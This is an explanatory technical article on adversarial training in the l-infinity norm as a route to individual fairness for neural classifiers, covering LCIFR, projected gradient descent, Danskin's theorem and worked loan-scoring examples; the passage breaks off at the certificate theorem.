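# Adversarial training in the l-infinity norm as a way to make neural classifiers individually fair

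## Individual fairness, local robustness and the terms used here

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A bank, for example, may use one to decide which loan applicants to accept. Individual fairness requires the classifier to give similar people the same decision, or nearly the same. Adversarial training comes from work on protecting image classifiers against tampering. Engineers train a neural network on altered copies of its examples, choosing for each example the alteration that raises the network's error most. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) used adversarial training to obtain individual fairness. In its method, released as a tool named LCIFR, one network (the encoder) turns each person's data into a list of numbers (the representation) so that similar people end up close together. A classifier then learns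 to keep its decision constant within a small box around each person's representation.

### A loan applicant as a point in space

Take a bank that knows four things about an applicant: income, debt, years in the current job, and whether the applicant belongs to a certain racial group. The bank rescales income, debt and years so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. It records group membership as 1 or 0. An applicant is then a point with four coordinates. Logistic regression, about the simplest classifier there is, multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose training produced this one (the numbers are invented):

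score = 1.2 × income − 0.9 × debt + 0.5 × years + 0.7 × group − 0.85

The bank lends when the score is positive. An applicant with income 0.4, debt −0.1, years 0.2 and group 1 scores 0.52, so she gets the loan. The logistic function converts her score into a 63% probability of repayment. The points that score zero form the decision boundary, which is flat here. A neural network stacks many weighted sums with a nonlinear step between them, so its boundary can bend.

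Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. For logistic regression the loss is log(1 + e^(−y × score)), where y is +1 for a person who repaid and −1 for one who defaulted. If this applicant repays, the loss is 0.47; if she defaults, it is 0.99. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each number it depends on changes. Training computes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. Attacks on classifiers instead hold the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the applicant's features, which shows what small changes to those features would increase the loss fastest.

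### Individual and group fairness

The standard definition of individual fairness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They start from a distance d(x, y) between people, specific to the task at hand. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it public and open to dispute. Their classifier M is randomised: it gives each person a probability of each outcome. M is fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

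D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. This is a Lipschitz condition, meaning a cap on how fast the output may change as the input changes. With only two outcomes, and the usual choice of D, the left side is just the difference between two approval probabilities. If two applicants stand at distance 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, put a constant L in front of d, which makes the cap looser or tighter. They also prefer to call people at a small distance "comparable" rather than similar, since two such people may differ a great deal in race or gender.

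A classifier that treats everybody identically always meets the condition, so fairness in this sense is easy to achieve if accuracy does not matter. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the mapping with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the condition.

Group fairness compares averages instead. Demographic parity (also "statistical parity") requires that every group receive the favourable decision at the same rate. Equality of odds requires equal rates among people with the same true outcome, for instance among those who would repay. These statistics are easy to compute but don't guarantee fair treatment for any particular person. Dwork and colleagues describe an organisation that meets parity by deliberately picking unqualified members of a minority, to build a case against picking more of them later. Individual fairness doesn't guarantee group fairness either. If most members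 of a minority have low credit scores, and the distance between people depends on their credit scores, a lender can satisfy the Lipschitz condition and still show nearly the whole minority its worse offer. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, describe this as a tension between equal outcomes for groups and equal treatment for individuals.

### Adversarial examples and the l-infinity box

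Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes a person hardly notices can make a well-trained network misclassify a photograph. They called the altered inputs adversarial examples. In one case AlexNet, an image-recognition network of the time, labelled a series of altered pictures as ostriches. Random noise does much less harm than changes chosen to cause errors. On handwritten digits, one network kept 51% accuracy under noise heavy enough to make the images barely readable, while chosen changes with a small fraction of that strength reduced the attacked networks to 0%.

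*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the l-infinity norm to explain much of why tiny changes to an input can fool a classifier. The l-infinity norm of a change is the size of its largest coordinate, so the change (0.1, −0.1, 0.05, 0) has norm 0.1. All the points within l-infinity distance *r* of a centre form an l-infinity box, in which each coordinate can move by up to *r* independently of the others. For a linear score, the worst point in the box is the one where every coordinate has moved by the full *r* in the harmful direction, which changes the score by *r* times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of coordinates while the norm stays at *r*, so in an image with many pixels, many tiny changes add up to a large change in the score. In the paper's experiment, the error rate of a logistic regression that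 distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could move by 0.25.

A classifier is locally robust at a point, with radius *r*, if it gives the same decision to every point in the box of radius *r* around that point. In the loan example, the absolute values of the weights add up to 3.3, so moving within a box of radius 0.1 can shift the applicant's score of 0.52 by at most 0.33, and the classifier is locally robust there. At radius 0.16 the shift can reach 0.528, which is enough to change the decision. Local robustness of a neural network can't be checked with a sum like this, so one has to search the box for a point that changes the decision or prove that it contains none.

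### What the two properties share

*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) shows that individual fairness and local robustness can be written as the same condition, which requires any two inputs within some fixed distance of each other to have outputs within some fixed distance of each other. If the output is yes or no, the decision must be the same for all points within the fixed input distance of each input.

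Social scientists tested for unfairness in this way long before anyone attacked a neural network. In a correspondence study, researchers send employers résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, with some names more common among white applicants and others more common among Black applicants. Yurochkin and colleagues model their audit of a classifier on these studies. The auditor searches for a comparable input on which the classifier does worse, much as an attacker searches for a damaging perturbation.

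The sets differ, though. An attacker's set is a small ball because the attack is meant to go unnoticed, whereas a set of similar people may include a complete change of race or gender. In the loan example, changing only the applicant's racial group, from 1 to 0, lowers her score by 0.7 to −0.18. The bank then refuses her, even though the classifier is locally robust at radius 0.1.

The box would need a radius of 1 to cover the change of group. But it would then also contain applicants whose income is one standard deviation lower and whose debt is one standard deviation higher, and a lender has good reason to treat those people differently. *FairQuant* (2024), a work on certifying the fairness of neural networks, notes that increasing the radius to make a robustness checker cover individual fairness almost never works in practice. Ruoss and colleagues describe another problem when race has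 several categories and each gets its own coordinate. With a radius of 0.3, a person coded [1, 0, 0] can become [0.7, 0.3, 0] at most, and the largest entry still marks the same race. With a radius of 0.9, the box includes [0.9, 0.9, 0.9], which does not correspond to any real person.

One remedy is to change the distance. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) includes distances that give sensitive features zero weight, so two people who differ only in race are at distance zero. LCIFR instead puts the l-infinity box in the representation. Its encoder is meant to map each irregular set of similar people into a small region that such a box can enclose.

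Individual fairness and robustness also differ in scope. The condition of Dwork and colleagues covers every possible pair of people, while robustness research mostly concerns the neighbourhood of one given input. Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, stress that individual fairness imposes the same constraint at every point, while the robustness guarantee they built on has a radius that varies from point to point. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, call the two versions global and local individual fairness. LCIFR is local because each of its proofs covers one person. Benussi and colleagues rightly object that a model could still be unfair to people whom nobody has checked. How much this matters depends partly on how one defines "similar".

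### The similarity rule

Ruoss and colleagues replace the distance with a similarity rule φ, which takes two people and returns 1 if they count as similar and 0 if they do not. The similar set of a person x contains every real or possible person whom φ counts as similar to x. Individual fairness at x means that the classifier gives everyone in this set the same decision.

Their rules are short logical formulas that a non-specialist can read. Under one rule, for a dataset of law students, two people are similar if they match in everything except race and gender. Another rule compares only numerical features and allows each to differ by up to 0.3 standard deviations, which is about four years for age in a census dataset. A more elaborate rule allows an age difference of about 2.6 years for people below 37 and about 5.3 years for people above 37.

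Rules of the first kind sort people into separate clusters, and a classifier can easily treat everyone in a cluster the same. Rules with a numerical tolerance are harder to satisfy. If a 30-year-old is similar to a 33-year-old, who is similar to a 36-year-old, and so on, then a classifier that obeyed the rule for everybody would have to give the 30-year-old and an otherwise identical 60-year-old the same decision. The same reasoning applies to the other numerical features, which would leave the classifier with hardly any decisions to make. Any useful classifier must therefore break such a rule for some people near its decision boundary, so it makes sense to measure the share of people for whom fairness holds, as Ruoss and colleagues do.

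A classifier that never reads the race column automatically satisfies the rule "same in everything but race", but it may still use the applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race, as lenders did in redlining. Yeom and Fredrikson conclude only that a hiring model that is fair under such a rule "does not directly use race to discriminate".

### Regulator, producer and consumer

McNamara and colleagues divide the work of fair classification among three parties, again using a loan as the example. The data regulator, such as a government authority, oversees fairness. The data producer, such as a credit bureau, turns the raw records it holds into a cleaned representation. The data consumer (their term is "data user"), such as a bank, sees only that representation and trains its own classifier on it. Because a bank cares mainly about predicting defaults, it makes sense to place responsibility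 for fairness elsewhere. The three parties may also be departments of one company.

In LCIFR the regulator chooses φ, the producer trains the encoder, and the consumer trains the classifier. The consumer does not need to know φ. It receives each person's representation and a radius, and must show that its classifier is locally robust in the box of that radius around the representation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, describes the approach as reducing fairness to a certifiable local robustness property of the consumer's classifier.

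LCIFR requires more of the consumer than some related schemes do. In *FARE* (2022), which applies the same division of labour to group fairness, the producer issues a bound that holds for any classifier trained on the representation, even one built to discriminate. An LCIFR certificate exists only if the consumer's own classifier passes the test, so the consumer has a reason to use adversarial training. Ruoss and colleagues concede that the approach also fails if the producer ignores the rule or sets out to learn a discriminatory representation.

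### Adversarial debiasing is something else

The word "adversarial" has a second, unrelated use in fairness research. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) trains two networks against each other. A predictor makes the decision, such as whether a person's income is above a threshold, and an adversary predicts a protected attribute, such as gender, from the predictor's output. The predictor is trained to be accurate while making the adversary fail. If the adversary can do no better with the output than without it, the output carries no information about gender, which satisfies demographic parity. If the adversary also receives the true label, the target becomes equality of odds, which Zhang and colleagues reached to within 1% on census data.

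Both of those are group properties. The adversary in that method is a network with its own weights, and it never alters anyone's data. In adversarial training, the "adversary" is instead a search, repeated for each training example, for the point in a box where the classifier's loss is highest.

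## How l-infinity adversarial training works

### The objective

Ordinary training minimises a classifier's average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the average of something larger, the highest loss anywhere in a box around each example. In LCIFR the examples are representations, and the consumer solves

min over w of E [ max over z′ in B(z, δ) of L(w, z′, y) ]

where w is the list of the classifier's weights, z a person's representation and y the correct label. B(z, δ) is the l-infinity box of radius δ around z, L(w, z′, y) is the loss at a point z′ in that box, and E is the average over people. Producer and consumer agree on δ, the training radius, in advance, and it is the same for everyone. The loss compares the prediction at z′ with the true label, whereas some related methods compare it with the prediction at z.

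The maximum loss bounds the loss at every point in the box. If the point with the highest loss is on the correct side of the decision boundary, so is every other point, and the classifier is locally robust there. With two classes and the logistic loss, this happens when the maximum is below 0.69, the loss on the boundary.

The statistician Abraham Wald studied problems of this form in the 1930s and 1940s, when he worked on decision rules that minimise the largest possible risk. In robust optimisation, one likewise chooses the plan that does best under the worst values of whatever one cannot control. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in their 2014 paper on adversarial examples. It builds an adversarial example in a single step by moving every coordinate by the full radius in whichever direction raises the loss. Engineers then added such examples to their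 training data.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated FGSM as a rough, one-step attempt at the inner maximum. They described attacks on a trained network as attempts to solve the inner problem, and training a network to withstand attacks as an attempt to solve the outer one. Earlier researchers had posed much the same min-max problem, judged the inner problem too hard, and replaced the loss with a linear approximation. Mądry and colleagues instead searched the box in several smaller steps and found that this worked well in practice. Ruoss and colleagues adopted their objective for LCIFR.

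### The exact solution for logistic regression

In most of the LCIFR experiments, the consumer's classifier is a logistic regression, for which the inner maximum has an exact formula. The margin is y × (w·z + b), where w·z + b is the classifier's score, a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. The margin is positive when the classifier is right. The loss falls as the margin grows, so the worst point in the box has the smallest margin.

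As in the loan example, that is the corner where every coordinate has moved by the full radius in the harmful direction, so the margin shrinks by δ times the sum of the absolute weights:

worst margin = y × (w·z + b) − δ × ‖w‖₁

That sum is the l1 norm of the weights, written ‖w‖₁. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) uses the same reduction for perturbation sets of other shapes. The margin then shrinks by the radius times the dual norm of the weights, which is the l1 norm when the set is an l-infinity box.

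For example, suppose a classifier has weights w = (2, −1) and b = 0, and a person at z = (0.5, 0.2) has the correct label +1. Her margin is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. The l1 norm of the weights is 3, so at δ = 0.1 the worst margin is 0.8 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.5. The worst point is (0.4, 0.3), since lowering the first feature and raising the second both reduce her margin. At δ = 0.3 the worst point is (0.2, 0.5), where the margin is −0.1, so the classifier gets some points in the box wrong. The loss is 0.37 at her own representation, 0.47 at the worst point for δ = 0.1 and 0.74 at the worst point for δ = 0.3.

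With a learning rate of 1, one gradient step on her logistic loss adds q × y × z′ to the weights, where z′ is the point used for training and q is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label there. At the clean point, q is 0.310, so the weights become (2 + 0.310 × 0.5, −1 + 0.310 × 0.2) = (2.155, −0.938). At the worst point for δ = 0.3, q is 0.525, so the weights become (2 + 0.525 × 0.2, −1 + 0.525 × 0.5) = (2.105, −0.738).

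| Point used for the update | New weights | l1 norm | Margin at z | Worst margin, δ = 0.1 | Worst margin, δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, −1) | 3 | 0.800 | 0.500 | −0.100 |
| Clean point (0.5, 0.2) | (2.155, −0.938) | 3.093 | 0.890 | 0.581 | −0.038 |
| Worst point for δ = 0.1, (0.4, 0.3) | (2.151, −0.887) | 3.038 | 0.898 | 0.594 | −0.013 |
| Worst point for δ = 0.3, (0.2, 0.5) | (2.105, −0.738) | 2.843 | 0.905 | 0.621 | 0.052 |

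One update at the worst point for δ = 0.3 makes the classifier locally robust at that radius, while the clean update does not. Part of the difference comes from the larger q, which makes the step longer. But even with the same q of 0.525, the clean update would have brought the worst margin to only 0.005.

The l1 column shows where the rest comes from. An update at the worst point adds q × (y × z − δ × sign(w)) to the weights. Ordinary training uses the first term, and the second pulls every nonzero weight towards zero by the same amount, q × δ. This resembles an l1 penalty, a standard way to keep weights small, except that the pull weakens as the worst margin grows and q approaches zero, instead of staying constant.

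Adversarial training can also pull every weight to zero, so that the classifier ignores everybody's data. If the two classes are equally common, this happens when no coordinate separates their averages by more than 2δ, the full width of the box. Near w = 0, increasing the size of a weight changes the loss in proportion to δ minus half the gap between the class averages, so the loss cannot fall if the gap is at most 2δ. For example, if repayers average 0.2 on every coordinate and defaulters average −0.2, a radius of 0.2 makes all the weights zero.

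Adversarial training reduces accuracy less when the classifier is more flexible. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, use the objective of Mądry and colleagues but let the decision boundary take any shape. They prove that training with radius δ moves the boundary away from the most accurate one by at most a constant times δ if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and by at most a constant times √δ if it has corners. These bounds apply to l-infinity boxes, among other perturbation shapes. They contrast this result with earlier work that constructed tasks where no linear classifier can have both a small ordinary error and a small error under perturbation.

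*The best algorithm for adversarial training* adds that the weight-update method should also suit the l-infinity box. Gradient descent is implicitly biased toward certain solutions, which may not be the ones with the widest margin in l-infinity distance. For linear models, the paper turns to steepest descent in the dual norm.

### Searching the box of a neural network

For a neural network, where no formula gives the worst point, Mądry and colleagues search for it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite its name the method climbs: it is descent on the negative of the loss. Training alternates between this search and ordinary weight updates:

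1. Pick a random starting point z′ in the box around z.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z′.
3. Move every coordinate of z′ by a fixed step α, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Clip z′ to the box: set any coordinate that has gone outside back to the nearest edge.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
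6. Hold z′ fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at z′, and take a training step. Then go on to the next examples.

The producer in LCIFR uses a similar search for a different purpose. While training the encoder, it runs 25 search steps of size 0.05 to look for similar people whose representations are too far apart.

Step 3 uses only the sign of the gradient in each coordinate and ignores its size. Over a short distance the loss is nearly linear, so a move changes it by about the sum, over all coordinates, of the gradient times the distance moved. In an l-infinity box, each coordinate can move the full distance regardless of the others, so the loss rises most when every coordinate does so in the direction of its gradient's sign. Under Euclidean distance, moving further along one coordinate leaves less room for the others, and the best direction is that of the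 gradient itself. For example, with a gradient of (3, 1) and a limit of 0.1 per coordinate, the sign step (0.1, 0.1) raises the loss by about 0.4, while the longest move along the gradient that fits in the box, (0.1, 0.033), raises it by only about 0.33. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a proposition that the sign step is an exact solution to the inner problem when the loss is replaced by its linear approximation. Mądry and colleagues also mention that the step size is easier to choose because a sign step always has the same length, however small the gradient.

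For logistic regression, the gradient with respect to z′ points along w or against it everywhere, so its signs never change. One FGSM step of size δ from the centre therefore reaches the worst corner, such as (0.4, 0.3) in the example, and a longer search cannot find a higher loss. In a neural network, the signs can change as z′ moves away from the centre. If the loss peaks a short distance from the centre and then falls, one large step overshoots the peak.

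The step size and the number of steps together limit how far the search can move. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. The search can therefore move up to 0.4 in each coordinate, enough to get from the centre of the box to any edge but not across its full width of 0.6. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used a radius of 8 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, with seven steps of 2. If the steps are too few or too short, the search can't reach much of the box. If they are too long, it skips over peaks, and because sign steps don't get shorter near a peak, it ends up moving back and forth around it.

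A network can learn to withstand a weak search without becoming robust. Mądry and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples. It classified 95.1% of FGSM test images correctly but 0% of the images produced by seven PGD steps. The single step yields such a narrow range of examples that the network can learn to recognise them. This problem mostly disappears at small radii, where the loss is close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same points as PGD. When trained with seven PGD steps, the same network classified 50.0% of images correctly against a seven-step search and 45.8% against a 20-step search. The MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps and 89.3% against 100 steps with the best of 20 random starts. Longer searches therefore found some errors that the training search would have missed, but not many.

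To check whether PGD was missing points with much higher loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of five images per dataset. The runs ended in many different places, with perturbations nearly at right angles to one another, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that the runs could have missed a few isolated points with much higher loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* also cautions that a network can appear robust because its gradients are uninformative or the attack is too weak.

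### Danskin's theorem

Step 6 holds the point z′ constant when it updates the weights, although the worst point depends on the weights and may move when they change. Danskin's theorem, from 1966, gives conditions under which one may ignore that movement.

Write g(w, z′) for the loss at z′, and φ(w) for its maximum over the box. Suppose that g is differentiable in w and that its gradient varies continuously with both w and z′. Then φ has a slope in every direction h, and the slope is

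φ′(w; h) = max over all worst points z\* of h · ∇g(w, z\*)

where ∇g is the gradient with respect to the weights. If there is only one worst point, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of g at that point, so training can find the worst point, freeze it and differentiate as usual. A small change in the weights either leaves the worst point where it was, in the same corner of the box, or shifts it slightly near the top of a peak. Since the loss is nearly flat there, the shift makes no difference to a first approximation. Logistic regression offers a check: differentiating the formula for the worst margin gives the same update as differentiating the ordinary loss at the worst corner.

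Neural networks break two of the theorem's assumptions. First, most of them use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the loss has a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks take up no volume, so training practically never lands on one. Second, and more seriously, PGD finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest point in the box. They therefore apply the theorem to a smaller region in which that point is the highest. The weight update then lowers the maximum over that region.

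When the search finds only a local maximum, a training step that lowers the loss there can still raise it elsewhere in the box, near a higher peak that the search missed. The reported training loss is also only a lower bound on the true maximum, so a fall in it does not prove that the true maximum is falling. *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (2020), a survey, limits algorithms based on Danskin's theorem to problems whose inner maximization can be solved efficiently, which generally excludes neural networks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply, but defends the procedure because trained networks hold up well against the kind of perturbation they were trained on.

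*Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of the theorem for approximate worst points. That version still requires a continuously differentiable function, so it does not cover ReLU networks. It also would not help much when the search stops at a local maximum far below the global maximum.

### When several points are equally bad

Mądry and colleagues also drew a stronger conclusion from the theorem: even if several points tie for the highest loss, updating the weights with the gradient at any one of them lowers the maximum. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is false, because the update can raise the maximum no matter how small the learning rate is.

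The mistake in the original proof is to infer that, because moving the weights along the gradient increases φ, moving them the opposite way decreases it. This is correct when there is a single worst point, but when there are several, a different one can become the worst as soon as the weights move. Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, gives a counterexample. Let the loss be w × s, where s may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so that the maximum is |w|. At w = 0, every s ties. Choosing s = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so the update makes w negative and |w| increases.

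In that example w = 0 is already the best value, so no update could have helped. But the same thing can happen in adversarial logistic regression when there is room for improvement. Let the weights be (1, 0), the radius 0.1, and the person's representation (0.15, 0) with label +1. The worst margin is 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05, and because the second weight is zero, every point in the box whose first coordinate is 0.05 gives this margin. Suppose the search stops at (0.05, −0.1). The update adds some positive multiple c of this point to the weights, which become (1 + 0.05c, −0.1c), and the worst margin shrinks to 0.05 − 0.0075c. An update at the equally bad point (0.05, 0) would have raised it to 0.05 + 0.0025c.

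Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), that uses several adversarial examples per training example. DDi computes the gradient at each one and looks for the best weighted average of those gradients (*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, 2024). In the example above, the points (0.05, −0.1) and (0.05, 0.1) average to (0.05, 0), which gives the helpful update.

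In logistic regression, such ties arise only when a weight is exactly zero. For neural networks, Cevher reports that searches from different starting points end far apart but with almost the same loss. Mądry and colleagues had found this pattern reassuring because it suggested that PGD was not missing points with much higher loss. It also means that many points are nearly tied. A near-tie doesn't violate the theorem, which is about infinitely small steps, but a real training step may be large enough that a different point then has the highest loss.

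Still, the flaw seems to do limited harm in practice. On CIFAR-10, DDi improved robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. But PGD gave better results for networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal signals. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

### Which loss the search should maximise

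Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) object to the inner problem itself in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. The search is meant to find a misclassified point in the box, but classification error jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful gradient. The search therefore maximises a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class). Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, up to a constant factor, so lowering it in the weight update pushes down the error too, but raising it in the search may leave the error unchanged.

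Their example needs more than two classes. Suppose there are ten, and the first is correct. At one point in the box, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, the second class 0.09 and each of the others 0.10. The decision is right, and the cross-entropy loss is 2.21. At another point, the correct class gets 0.49 and the second class 0.51. The decision is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. A search that maximises cross-entropy picks the first point and misses the error.

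In their method, BETA, Robey and colleagues therefore give the search a different objective from the weight update, which is why they call the game "non-zero-sum". For each wrong class, the search maximises the score of that class minus the score of the correct one, and it keeps the point with the largest difference across all wrong classes. If the largest difference in the box is positive, the classifier gets that point wrong; otherwise, the box contains no errors. Training then lowers the cross-entropy at the point found. This test is exact only when the search finds the true maximum, so BETA has the same problem with local maxima as PGD. It also runs one search per wrong class.

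As an attack, BETA reduced the accuracy of nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks of the time to within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of their accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that takes much more computation. BETA made less difference as a training method. Against a strong attack called APGD, the best saved version of a network trained with ten-step BETA classified 44.3% of images correctly, compared with 44.4% for ten-step PGD. The final versions scored 44.1% with BETA and 42.6% with PGD, because BETA avoided robust overfitting, the loss of robustness late in training.

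This objection does not apply to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan. With two classes, cross-entropy depends only on the difference between the two scores and rises whenever that difference moves towards the wrong class. The point with the highest loss is therefore also the point closest to an error, or deepest into one. The gradients of the two objectives also have the same signs, so with sign steps PGD and BETA follow the same path. Ruoss and colleagues tested LCIFR only on two-class problems. The objection would matter to a consumer who sorted people into, say, five risk bands.

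### Does the alternation converge?

Convergence guarantees exist for "convex-concave" games, where the loss is bowl-shaped in the weights and dome-shaped in the perturbation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) cites a guarantee that alternating between descent and ascent and averaging the results reaches a solution of precision e in on the order of 1/e² steps. These guarantees don't apply to neural networks, whose loss has neither shape.

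Logistic regression is not convex-concave either, since its loss is convex in the perturbation as well as in the weights. But the formula for the worst margin removes the inner problem and leaves one that is convex in the weights. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) uses this convexity in its proofs, along with the fact that each update is a subgradient step, the counterpart of a gradient step for functions with kinks. A subgradient step sometimes raises the loss, as in the example with weights (1, 0), but it still brings the weights closer to the best ones if the learning rate is small enough. So the error that Latorre and colleagues found isn't a problem for a consumer who trains a logistic regression, as long as the learning rate shrinks over time.

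The case that adversarial training converges for neural networks is mostly empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Robey and colleagues credit Mianjy and Arora with a convergence guarantee for two-class problems in which the search maximises a "reflected" form of the cross-entropy. BETA has no such guarantee, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which presents the method again, leaves the analysis to future work.

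*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) notes that all the computation adversarial training adds to ordinary training goes into finding the perturbation, and proposes a method that skips this search. The method uses the pattern of active and inactive units to identify the directions in which the network amplifies changes most strongly, without computing any gradient with respect to the input. Training then penalises the network's response to changes of a given size along those directions.

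## Why a robust classifier treats similar people alike

Adversarial training gives the consumer a classifier whose decision stays the same throughout a small box around most people's representations. This makes the classifier fair only if the producer's encoder maps everyone similar to a person into that person's box.

### Training the encoder

Ruoss and colleagues want the encoder f to satisfy one condition for every person x and every similar person x′:

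φ(x, x′) = 1 ⟹ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ ≤ δ

Similar people may then differ by at most δ, the training radius, in any coordinate of the representation. Gradient descent can't work on this condition directly, because an implication is either true or false and has no slope. Ruoss and colleagues therefore turn it into a loss, using rules that Fischer, Balunović and colleagues set out in *DL2* (2019):

- An inequality t ≤ t′ becomes max(t − t′, 0), the amount by which it fails.
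- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two losses.
- "A or B" becomes their product.
- "Not" moves inwards until it reaches a comparison, which it reverses: "not (t ≤ t′)" becomes t′ < t.

The resulting loss is zero exactly when the constraint holds. Fischer and colleagues also wanted the loss to have a useful slope where the constraint fails, which an older translation, Probabilistic Soft Logic, does not always provide. In their example, two numbers that should both equal 1 start at 0.2. The older loss is flat there, but gradient descent on the DL2 loss, |x₀ − 1| + |x₁ − 1|, increases both numbers.

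"If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the encoder's loss is the product of the losses for "not A" and "B". Suppose δ is 0.1 and two people count as similar if their incomes differ by at most 0.3 standard deviations. A pair whose incomes differ by 0.1 has representations 0.25 apart, which exceeds δ by 0.15. The pair is within the similarity limit by 0.2, so "not similar" has a loss of 0.2, and the product is 0.03. If the incomes differed by 0.4, "not similar" would be true and its loss would be 0, so the product would be 0 however far apart the representations were. Taken literally, the formula gives very little weight to pairs just inside the limit of 0.3, although separating them is just as unfair.

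Random pairs of similar people would rarely include the ones whom the encoder separates most, so the producer uses PGD to search each person's similar set for a counterexample, then updates the encoder to reduce the loss on it. A counterexample x′ must be similar to x but more than δ away in the representation. Adding up a loss for each requirement works badly because the losses differ in size and the search tends to reduce only one. Fischer and colleagues instead remove from the loss any requirement that a simple projection can enforce, such as "income within 0.3 of x", and clip x′ back into the allowed range after every step.

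The search only has to minimise max(δ − distance, 0), which reaches zero as soon as x′ is more than δ away. It can therefore stop at a mild violation even when the similar set contains a much worse one. When the search finds no more counterexamples, Ruoss and colleagues say the encoder satisfies the condition "empirically", which is weaker than proving that it does.

### Categories as fractions

DL2 has no useful translation for categories such as race, and small boxes around their 0-or-1 coordinates don't work either, as the first section explained. Ruoss and colleagues let each race coordinate of x′ take any value from 0 to 1 and rescale the coordinates after every step so they sum to 1. The search can then move gradually from one race to another, through mixtures such as 20% of one race, 30% of another and 50% of a third.

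No real person belongs to a mixture of categories, but every real category counts as a mixture with all its weight on one category. An encoder that met the condition for all mixtures would therefore meet it for all real people. However, the search may return an impossible person, and the encoder then adapts to a violation that affects nobody. Allowing mixtures can't make the condition stricter for an encoder without a hidden layer, like the one Ruoss and colleagues used for the law school data, because the largest distance then always occurs at a real category. For deeper encoders, they report only that this relaxation "works well in practice". The later proofs use whole categories, so any error from the relaxation may make the encoder worse without invalidating a certificate.

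### Keeping the representation useful

An encoder that sent everyone to the same point would satisfy the condition perfectly and tell the consumer nothing. The producer therefore trains a classifier q of its own alongside the encoder and minimises

L_C(q(f(x)), y) + γ × L_F(x)

where L_C is the loss of q's prediction, L_F is the loss from the similarity rule, and γ is the fairness weight. The classifier q is only there to keep information about y in the representation, and the consumer trains a separate one. If the producer doesn't know what the consumer will predict, it can add a decoder that tries to reconstruct the original features, which preserves information for other tasks.

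The encoder can meet this objective without bringing similar people closer together relative to everyone else. If it divides every representation by 10 and q multiplies its weights by 10, q's predictions stay the same while all distances shrink tenfold. Ruoss and colleagues train with weight decay, a mild penalty on large weights, which discourages this rescaling but doesn't rule it out. Shrinking wouldn't produce extra certificates, because a person's distance to the decision boundary shrinks along with the region her similar set occupies. But it would hurt the consumer's adversarial training, because δ stays fixed while the classes move closer together. A δ that is too large can drive all the weights of a logistic regression to zero.

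### The certificate theorem

A NeurIPS reviewer of Ruoss and colleagues' paper pointed out that an arbitrary classifier may be unfair even when the representation places similar people very close together, since its decision boundary can run between them. The theorem therefore requires conditions on both the encoder and the classifier.

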